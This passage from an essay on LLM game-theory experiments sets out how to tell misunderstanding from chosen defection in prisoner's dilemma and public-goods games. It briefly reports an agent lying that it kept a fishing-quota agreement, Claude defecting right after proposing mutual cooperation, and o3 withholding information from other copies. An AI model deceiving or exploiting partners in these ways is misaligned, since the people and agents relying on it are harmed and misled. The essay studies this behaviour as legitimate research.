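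Neither explanation easily accounts for the results from Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude's difference rose from −23 points when the penalties were multiplied by 0.1 to +21 when they were multiplied by 0.25. The story was the same at both scales, so an ambiguous story can't explain the change unless the numbers also had some effect. A misreading would have to happen mainly when the numbers are small, as the earlier paper suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Decimal formatting is an unlikely cause, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its overall cooperation by only about one percentage point.

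The older models in the *FAIRGAME* experiment mostly responded to personas as expected. When a selfish player met a cooperative one, the cooperative player usually received the higher penalty. If both had mistaken the penalties for rewards, the selfish player would have received the higher penalty. Models can therefore play this game without making that mistake, although an average over four models could hide some cases of it.

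### Testing for a reversal

The simplest check is a comprehension question in a separate call, such as "Is a result of 2 better or worse for you than a result of 6?" An experimenter should ask it at every scale and in every language, because the persona results suggest that a model might get it right in one version and wrong in another.

Han and colleagues couldn't have found the mistake by checking their logs. They confirmed that the program recorded the intended penalties for every pair of moves, but it would have done so even if every model had misread those penalties.

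Rewriting the payoffs can separate a misreading from an ambiguous story. An experimenter could tell players how many years they will have taken off a ten-year sentence, subtracting each penalty from 10:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 4 (other gets 4) | 10 (other gets 0) |
| **Player plays B** | 0 (other gets 10) | 8 (other gets 8) |

The story, the incentives and the meaning of A (defection) are unchanged, but higher numbers are now better. If Qwen had been reading penalties as rewards, the cooperative persona should now make it cooperate more. If it had been trying to help the police, the reversal should remain. Changing the persona to "You are cooperative towards the other suspect" would test the second explanation directly. A general preference for gains over losses could also change the overall cooperation rate, so the difference in cooperation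 between personas is the better measure.

Han and colleagues suggest removing the story or the persona while keeping the numbers. Every player in their experiment had a persona, so we don't know how Qwen or Grok would have played without one. Phelps (2025) included a control role alongside cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish roles when testing GPT-3.5. A control like this would show whether one persona or both cause the reversal.

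Another option is to remove the numbers. Buscemi and colleagues retold the game as a story about plane-crash survivors, with consequences such as starvation instead of numerical penalties. They report that cooperation remained consistently high, but also that most of the original games favoured defection, so it's unclear how much the change affected play.

### An error in the Arabic and Chinese prompts

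Han and colleagues found that the framework's Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward, so a model that followed the prompt could get the objective wrong. Native speakers had edited Buscemi and colleagues' automatic translations of the prompts, but the contradiction remained.

Han and colleagues kept the error so that their prompts would match the published framework, and they warn that differences between languages may come from this wording. The wording can't have caused the changes within a language when the penalties are multiplied by different amounts, because it stayed the same. It may still have influenced how models responded to the numbers.

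The published averages suggest that the wording affected Grok. With the penalties multiplied by 10, Grok cooperated in almost every round in English, French and Vietnamese, so its persona can have made almost no difference in those languages. But its average cooperation rate across all five languages was 20.6 percentage points lower with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one. Almost all of that difference must have come from Arabic and Chinese, where Grok must have cooperated about 95% of the time with the selfish persona and about 44% with the cooperative one. The results with the penalties multiplied by 1,000 are nearly the same.

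We would expect this if the faulty sentence had led Grok to treat penalties as rewards in some games, but that can't be the whole explanation. With the penalties multiplied by 100, even the largest possible differences in Arabic and Chinese are too small to produce Grok's average of −51.5 points, so the other three languages must have averaged about −32 points or lower. By the same calculation, Qwen must also have reversed its personas in those three languages, by an average of at least 37 points at every scale. The prompts in those languages didn't contain the contradiction, so Qwen either overlooked the instruction to minimise its penalty or reversed the personas for another reason.

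Publishing the persona results separately for each language would make this indirect calculation unnecessary. To test the sentence's effect, an experimenter could correct it in the Arabic and Chinese prompts and put the faulty version in the English one. If the change in play then appeared in English and disappeared in Arabic and Chinese, the language couldn't be the cause.

### Does the language of the prompt prime defection?

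*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* claims that a prompt's language shapes a model's strategy through what it calls "Linguistic-Cultural Priming". Its main text reports that the share of always-defect labels was highest in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and that the share of always-cooperate labels was lowest in Arabic. The paper suggests that the models may have learned cultural patterns from their training data.

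The labels cover the same models and five languages as the *FAIRGAME* experiment, so they probably come from games with the faulty Arabic and Chinese prompts. A player prompted in Arabic with a cooperative persona might have followed the instruction to maximise its reward and chosen A in every round, and the classifier would then have labelled it "always defect". We therefore can't attribute the Arabic result to the language or to culture.

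But the wording doesn't adequately explain the reported pattern either. The same mistake would make selfish players choose B and be labelled always-cooperate, yet Arabic had the fewest always-cooperate labels. The Chinese prompt contains the same contradiction, but the paper describes Chinese as relatively cooperative. Models may have resolved the contradiction differently depending on the language and the persona, and the published labels don't show how.

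The paper's appendix also contradicts its main text. The appendix reports the most always-defect labels in English and the most always-cooperate labels in Vietnamese. It attributes defection in English to an individualistic training corpus and cooperation in Vietnamese to community-oriented norms. One could find a cultural explanation for either ranking, so sounding plausible is little evidence that an explanation is correct.

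The later results of Han and colleagues don't show a consistent effect of Arabic. Averaged over the penalty scales, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated least in Arabic (about 46% and 59%), while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated most in Arabic (about 84%). Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese. The model accounted for 45.4% of the variation in average cooperation between combinations of model, language and scale, and language alone accounted for 1.5%. Another 17.0% came from language affecting models differently. These results conflict with the earlier paper's claim that the ranking of languages was stable across models and that language mattered more than the model.

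However, these averages could hide a reversal in the personas' effects. Suppose that in English a model cooperates 80% of the time with a cooperative persona and 20% with a selfish one, and that in Arabic these rates are swapped. Its average is 50% in both languages, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the language made no difference.

### Replies that the program can't read

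The program that Han and colleagues used recorded a defection if it couldn't read a reply after three attempts. Each collection run had a 2% limit on these default moves, but the program checked it only after the run and flagged any excess. Detailed records survive only for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none of that model's 40,000 decisions needed a second attempt. For the other models, nobody can now work out how the defaults were spread across languages and penalty scales.

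The distribution of defaults matters because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one condition. Each model made 40,000 decisions, 800 for each combination of language and scale. If a run covered all 40,000, a 2% limit would allow 800 defaults, enough to account for every decision in one combination.

Recording unreadable replies as defection can create an apparent effect of payoff scale, although Han and colleagues argue that these defaults could only make the effect look smaller. Suppose a model would cooperate in 50% of rounds at every scale, but the program can't read 10% of its replies at the largest scale. The recorded cooperation rate there would fall to 45%. Qwen's recorded cooperation fell slightly as the penalties grew, and more unreadable replies at higher penalties could have contributed to the decline, though there is no evidence that they did.

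A default can also cause real defections later in the game. If a default defection replaces one opening move in a game between two tit-for-tat players, they will take turns defecting. After ten rounds, the cooperation rate will be 50% instead of 100%, although only one of the ten defections was a default.

Experimenters can avoid this by recording an unreadable reply as missing and ending the game there. If they have already used defaults, they should report how many occurred for each model, language and scale, and repeat the analysis using only the rounds before the first default in each game. Treating all the defaults as cooperation would correct the recorded moves but not the moves players made in response.

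The program that extracts moves from replies can record the wrong one, for example by logging A for "Option A would leave my partner with 10, so I choose Option B." Counting unreadable replies doesn't reveal these errors, but a researcher can check for them by comparing a random sample of replies with the log. Finding no errors in 150 replies puts the error rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. It is best to sample recorded defections separately, because the errors may be mostly in one direction, such as cooperation recorded as defection.

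### Swapped labels and a preference for the first option

A program may also attach the right label to the wrong payoff. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* prints its smallest-scale table with two cells swapped, so that a player who chooses A against B gets 1 and the other gets 0. If those are penalties, B is better whatever the other player does, and both players also do best by choosing B, so there is no dilemma and playing A is a mistake. This may be only a printing error, but if models had received the same table, the program would have recorded that mistake as defection.

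One way to check the scoring is to run simple programs with known moves in place of the models. In the original game, two programs that always play B should each receive 20 penalty points after ten rounds. If one always plays A and the other always plays B, they should receive 0 and 100 respectively. This test wouldn't catch an error in a translated prompt, so someone also has to check the final prompt in every language, including the sentence that states the objective.

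Even with correct labels, a model may tend to choose the letter A or whichever option comes first. Because A always means defection in these games, that tendency would look like defection in the log. This bias can't explain the persona reversal on its own, since a fixed tendency to choose A would lower cooperation with both personas.

To measure a model's preference for the letter A, an experimenter can make A the cooperative option in half the games and the defecting option in the rest. Suppose a model cooperates in 40% of rounds when A means defection and 70% when A means cooperation. Its average cooperation rate is 55%, and it chooses A in 65% of all rounds, 15 points more than if the letter made no difference. A model that always chose A would go from 0% to 100% cooperation. A model that misread penalties as rewards but ignored the letters would have the same recorded rate in both versions,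 so the experimenter can tell the two problems apart. Reversing the order of the options in the prompt for half the games in each group would separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position.

The order of the players can cause a similar problem. In the appendix to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Agent 1 defects more often than Agent 2. The paper suggests that models give higher status to the agent that the prompt names first.

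Personas could produce the same difference. Buscemi and colleagues report 18 kinds of game for each model, which fits three payoff tables, two versions of the information about the game's length, and three persona pairings. With only three pairings, the mixed pair must always have appeared in the same order, so one agent would have had the cooperative persona in two-thirds of the games and the other in one-third. If the role comparison used those games, it can't separate the effect of an agent's position from that of its persona. Han and colleagues used both orders, which avoids the problem.

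Another possible cause is that one agent sees the other's move too early. In the published outline of the *FAIRGAME* code, the program adds Agent 1's move to the history before it builds Agent 2's prompt for the same round, so Agent 2 could react to that move. The outline is probably simplified, since the program can't calculate a payoff until both agents have moved. Saving the complete prompts would settle the question, because Agent 2's prompt for round 1 should contain no moves.

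## Separating misunderstanding from a chosen strategy

Saving the prompts and testing the parser can rule out most recording faults. The remaining defections may come from a strategy or from a misunderstanding. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher needs a definition of "chosen" that an experiment can test.

### What "chosen" can mean

As a working definition, a defection is chosen if the agent still defects when it has the relevant facts right, and defects less when the incentives change so that defecting no longer earns more points. Meeting both conditions doesn't show that the agent has intentions, because a ten-line program that calculates the expected points from each move and picks the higher-scoring one would also meet them.

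The facts a player needs depend on its strategy. A player who always defects needs only the payoffs, so a model that can't recall round 8 may still be choosing to defect.

*Social Priors* (2026) contains a case where the first condition is easy to check. Five agents shared a lake, and after the first month they agreed to take no more than 15 tons of fish each. One agent, named Luke and designed to be antisocial, asked for 25 tons in the second month, and the lake ran out of fish. Luke had noted in its private reply that 25 tons was over the limit, so it hadn't overlooked the agreement. When another agent challenged it, Luke claimed that it had tried to stay within 15 tons. The prompt for that reply included both the limit and Luke's own request, so missing information can't explain the false claim. *Social Priors* adds that the text doesn't establish any mental state. To check the second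 condition, a researcher would have to run the same situation with different incentives.

### Misreading that looks like random error

Moves alone can't show whether the first condition holds. Suppose two players are both trying to play tit-for-tat. One misreads the opponent's last move with probability q and copies what it thinks it saw. The other reads every move correctly but plays the wrong move with probability q. For both players, mistakes are independent across rounds.

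| Opponent's last move | Chance that the misreader cooperates | Chance that the error-prone player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 − q | 1 − q |
| Defect | q | q |

The opponent responds only to the moves actually played, so it treats the two players identically. Suppose a record has n rounds after the opening, and the player fails to copy the opponent in d of them. The player's moves then have probability

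qᵈ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

for either player. Because this is true of every possible record, no statistical method can tell the two apart from these rounds, however many games it uses.

The opening round is an exception, because there is nothing to misread yet. With q = 0.1, the error-prone player would defect in the opening round of about 10 in 100 games, and the misreader never would. But this difference helps only if execution errors are as common in the opening round as later.

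Win-stay lose-shift has the same problem, because misreading the opponent's last move always reverses the next move. The memory-one form of grim trigger does not. A grim player that defected in the last round defects again whatever the opponent did, so misreading the opponent never returns it to cooperation. If the player instead chose the wrong move 10% of the time, it would cooperate in a tenth of the rounds that follow its own defection. A researcher could use this difference to tell misreading from errors in choosing a move, but only after establishing that the player uses grim trigger.

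Misreadings can also go in one direction only. A tit-for-tat player would then appear to use a different strategy:

| What the player misreads | Cooperates after C | Cooperates after D | What the record looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share q of defections | 1 | q | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Every defection | 1 | 1 | Always cooperate |
| A share q of cooperative moves | 1 − q | 0 | Tit-for-tat with unprovoked defections |
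| Every cooperative move | 0 | 0 | One cooperative move, then constant defection |

A strict player who overlooks some defections has exactly the same probabilities as a generous one.

### How economists measured confusion in people

Economists have dealt with a similar problem in trying to explain why people cooperate so much in public-goods games. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of five and gave each person 60 tokens per round. A player earned 1 cent for each token they kept, while each token they contributed earned every member of the group half a cent, or 2.5 cents in total. Contributing nothing earns the individual the most, so a confused person who wants money can only err by contributing too much, which looks like cooperation.

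To measure confusion, Andreoni removed the reasons to cooperate. In one version, he paid people according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for first place to 65 cents for last, so contributing could only lower a person's rank. In another version, people saw their rank but were paid their ordinary earnings, which let him separate the effect of seeing the rank from the effect of being paid by rank.

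People contributed something in 72.3% of decisions in the ordinary game, 56.8% when they also saw their rank, and 25.5% when Andreoni paid them by rank. He attributed the 25.5% to confusion and the 31.3-point difference between the two versions with ranks to kindness. The remaining 15.5 points could come from either. If people were equally confused in all three versions, kindness accounts for between 43% and 65% of the cooperative decisions in the ordinary game. But they may have been more confused when paid by rank, since that rule is harder to understand.

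Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced the other group members with computers. They told each participant that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and announced the total before the participant decided. Contributing therefore could not help or influence anyone else. Participants still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in groups of people, so Houser and Kurzban attributed about 54% of the cooperation in the ordinary game to confusion.

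This calculation assumes that people were equally confused in both versions, but the changes over time give some reason to doubt it. Contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers, but only from 62% to 51% with people. If confusion was equal, contributions for social reasons must have risen from 16% to 37% of tokens during the game. That is possible, but people may instead have learned faster with computers, where the incentives were easier to understand. In a comment, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) used a different design that withheld the information people needed to understand the game. They found that learning while confused explained 41% of the change in contributions, whereas Houser and Kurzban had attributed all of the decline to reduced confusion.

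Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same behavioral types when they play with computers as when they play with other people. Some people match a computer's contributions even though the computer gains nothing, so matching alone isn't enough to show that a player cares about fairness.

Replacing a human partner with a computer can also create new mistakes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people cooperated less with a computer than with a person. Some believed the computer moved at random, but it played tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds. That false belief may partly explain the lower cooperation.

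Economists still disagree about how common confusion is, largely because they test for it with different questions. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made people answer a quiz correctly before they could play. Afterwards, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in another failed a question about how much to contribute to maximise their own earnings, given what the others had contributed. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in the second study failed a different question, which asked whether the best contribution depends on what the others give (it doesn't). People who get this wrong may think their contribution can influence the others within the same round, a mistake the first question doesn't detect.

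Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that people in Wang and colleagues' experiment still cooperated substantially with computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason. Confusion and social norms could each explain the contributions, so the disagreement is about which motives remain when a computer replaces the other players. An experimenter who replaces a language model's opponent with a program would face the same question.

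### A procedure for a language model's defections

Andreoni removed the reasons to cooperate and counted the cooperation that remained. An experimenter studying defection can instead remove the reasons to defect. This is the last of four steps. The earlier steps are easier with language models than with people, because an experimenter can present the same history as often as necessary.

A useful check is to ask the model, in the same round, about the fact that its move depends on. For a suspected tit-for-tat player, that fact is the opponent's last move. The comprehension questions described earlier cover most of the other facts.

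Models sometimes reveal a misunderstanding without being asked about the rules. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), where models exchanged messages as they played, Claude once described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although A was defection. In another trial, it proposed that both players choose B, the cooperative option, and then defected while the other player cooperated. The first message suggests that Claude had the labels wrong. The second shows no such mistake, and Claude might have defected to exploit its partner or because it lost track of its own proposal.

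If misreading causes a model's defections, it should defect more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Asking the question in a separate call avoids influencing the move, but it can hide this pattern because the model may misread in one call and not the other. Suppose a tit-for-tat player misreads the opponent's last move in 10% of calls, at random. Over 1,000 rounds in which the opponent cooperated the round before, the player gives about 100 wrong answers and defects about 100 times, but the two coincide in only about 10 rounds. It defects about 10% of the time whether its answer was right or wrong, even though every defection came from a misreading.

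The model's answer to a question about the game and its move have to come from the same reading of the history. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this by adding their question about the opponent to the reasoning the model had already written for that round. The model's real move came from the same reasoning without the question, so the question couldn't influence it. This method requires access to the full reasoning. Without that access, the experimenter can ask for the answer and the move in one reply, and run matching games without the question to see whether asking it changes the defection rate.

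Restating the payoffs, printing the totals, stating the opponent's last move, swapping the labels and naming the opponent's rule each correct a different problem in the prompt. The experimenter should make one of these changes at a time and replay the same history, because in a new game the first changed move would alter everything after it.

Suppose a model defects in 70 of 100 replays of a history in which the opponent has just cooperated. When the prompt adds "In the last round, the other player cooperated", the model defects in 20. When the experimenter instead adds a line that gives no missing information, "The next round is round 5", the model defects in 68. The fair comparison is between the two added lines, which differ by 48 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 36 to 60. Most of the original defections therefore depended on how the prompt presented the last move.

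Telling a model its opponent's rule needs more care, because correct information can make defection more attractive. A model that is told its opponent always cooperates can score more by defecting. The experimenter should therefore calculate the best reply to the stated rule before deciding how the repair should change the model's play.

One test is to change the payoffs so that cooperating always earns more than defecting. If T and S are both 2, while R and P keep their usual values of 3 and 1, cooperating earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. A model that understands the table and plays to earn points should stop defecting. If it continues, it may have misread the payoffs, be choosing a letter out of habit, or be playing to lower its opponent's score.

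This step needs a comparison in which the incentives stay the same. Han and colleagues found that multiplying every penalty by the same number moved Grok's cooperation rate by up to 64 percentage points, so if a model plays differently under new payoffs, the cause may be the size of the numbers rather than the incentives. Running the original payoff table at a few other scales shows how much cooperation to expect to vary with scale alone.

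The new payoffs also have to change which move is best. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) varied the return on contributions, the cost and effect of punishment, and the starting endowment in a public-goods game. Llama 3.3 70B still became more cooperative over time, and o1-mini defected more and more. This would be evidence against a chosen strategy only if one of the changes had made a different strategy more profitable. Higher returns also didn't raise people's contributions in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, although only 2.8% said they hadn't fully understood the task.

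The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the model plays to earn points and would not have defected without the problem named in the first column.

| Source of the defection | Answers in the same round | Defection after right and wrong answers | Repair and replay | Payoffs that favor cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen strategy | Right | Common after right answers | Little change | Defection falls |
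| Penalties and rewards reversed | Wrong about which result is better | Mostly after wrong answers | Falls when the prompt restates the objective | Defection continues |
| Misread history | Wrong about the last move or total | Mostly after wrong answers | Falls when the prompt states the fact | Defection falls |
| Mistaken belief about the opponent | Right about the history, wrong about the opponent's rule | Mostly after wrong answers about the rule | Falls when the prompt names the rule, if cooperation is the best reply | Defection falls |
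| Preference for a letter | Right | No difference | Moves to the other option when the labels swap | Little change |
| Random error | Right | No difference | Little change | Little change |

The incentive test alone can't identify a chosen strategy. A model that misreads the history also stops defecting when cooperation always has the higher payoff, because it no longer needs the history to find the best move. The repair test alone can't either, because repairs should change neither random errors nor a chosen strategy. Only a model with a chosen strategy answers comprehension questions correctly, changes little after repairs and responds clearly to incentives.

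### An experiment that separates ability from willingness

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used a similar approach in a game where withholding help gains a player nothing. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sending a piece was free, and the prompt told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. A copy could fail by not sending what others requested, or by not handling its own requests and submissions properly.

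A program took over one side of the exchange to help separate these failures. In one version, it made all the requests, so the models mainly had to answer them. In another, it answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a share of those a perfect program completed.

| Model | No automation | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
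|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information readily but struggled with its own tasks. OpenAI's o3 performed its tasks almost perfectly when a program answered its requests, so lack of ability doesn't explain its low score in the ordinary game. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information.

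The same conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6% of requests truthfully and completed half of the possible tasks. Its output fell by two-thirds when a program made the requests, which would be strange if its only problem were unwillingness to share. The program asked for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many requests badly, since automating one side of a game can change how hard the other side is to play.

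The researchers then gave the models explicit instructions about when to request, send and submit, which roughly doubled the output of those that had struggled with the task. They also offered a small bonus for sharing, which helped the models that had withheld information. These results match the table of predictions, in which repairs correct misunderstandings and incentives change choices. But the models gained nothing by withholding information, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting. The experiment therefore supports the method but is weak evidence about why models defect in that game.

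### Bounds when some decisions rest on a misunderstanding

Sometimes a researcher knows how many decisions rested on a misunderstanding but not which ones. Suppose a model defects in 40 of 100 decisions and misunderstands the game in 15. If all 15 misunderstood decisions were defections, the model defected in 25 of the 85 decisions it made with a correct understanding, or 29.4%. If none were, it defected in 40 of those 85, or 47.1%.

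In general, if d is the share of recorded defections and m is the share of misunderstood decisions, the defection rate among the rest lies between

max(0, (d − m)/(1 − m)) and min(1, d/(1 − m)).

The range widens quickly as m increases. With 5% misunderstood, it runs from 36.8% to 42.1%. With 40% misunderstood, it runs from zero to 66.7%, so the record is almost useless as evidence of what the model does when it understands the rules.

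These bounds describe only the decisions that the model understood. If it had understood everything, its defection rate could have fallen in a wider range, from 25% to 55%. The rate would be 25% if the 15 misunderstood decisions were all defections that would have become cooperation, and 55% if they were all cooperative and would have become defections.

The share of wrong answers can also understate the share of misunderstood decisions, because some correct answers are guesses. After the earlier correction for guessing, an accuracy of 85% on a two-option question means the model knows the answer in only 70% of cases. Raising m from 15% to 30% widens the bounds to 14.3% and 57.1%. None of these figures account for sampling error.

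A researcher who records the answer and the move together can often estimate the defection rate more precisely than these bounds allow. If 12 of the 15 misunderstood decisions were defections, then 28 of the other 85 were too, a rate of 32.9%.

### Objections to the procedure

A repair may steer the model as well as inform it. A prompt that repeats "the other player cooperated" could suggest that the experimenter wants cooperation. The line with no new information in the earlier example controls for adding text, but not for this hint. A better control is to use the same repair on histories in which the opponent has just defected. If the repair only corrects a tit-for-tat player's reading of the history, defection should rise after the opponent defects and fall after the opponent cooperates. If the repair pushes the model towards cooperation in general, defection would fall in both cases.

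A repair can also make understanding worse. *Is intuition really cooperative?* compared instructions for a public-goods game. With short instructions, 43.3% of people understood what was best both for themselves and for the group. Longer instructions with explanations and numerical examples lowered this to 31.8%, while a version with an added tool raised it to 51.4%. An experimenter should therefore ask the comprehension questions again after the repair. If the answers haven't improved, an unchanged defection rate doesn't show that the model chose to defect.

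Dropping the games in which a model fails the questions can bias the sample. The original plan for *The Impact of Praise on Cooperative Behavior in Three-Player Public Goods Games* was to exclude people who failed questions about the rules. But a large share failed, and understanding was related to how much people contributed, so excluding them would have changed the result.

The bias could be severe with language models, because they may misunderstand most often in the games where they defect most. GPT-4o-mini, for example, lost track of its total mainly against a constant defector. Suppose a model plays 50 games against a friendly opponent and defects in 10% of rounds, then plays 50 against a hostile one and defects in 80%. Its overall defection rate is 45%. If it passes the quiz in all the friendly games but in only 10 of the hostile ones, dropping the games it failed reduces the rate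 to about 22%, only because fewer of the remaining games are against the hostile opponent. Reporting the results separately for each opponent avoids this.

Repeating the quiz until the model passes, as Wang and colleagues did with people, doesn't ensure that the model understands the rules when it plays. A person may learn from the corrections, but a model that passes in a separate call carries nothing over to the call in which it moves, so repeating the quiz only gives it more chances to pass by luck.

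Finally, a wrong answer may be a slip by a model that uses the fact correctly when it plays. Asking for the same fact in two ways helps separate slips from stable misreadings. If a model slips independently on 15% of answers, it will get both versions wrong in only about 2% of rounds. If it gets both wrong in 12%, something about the prompt is misleading it consistently. Even then, the model may read the history differently when it chooses a move, so the experimenter still has to fix the prompt and see whether the defections stop.
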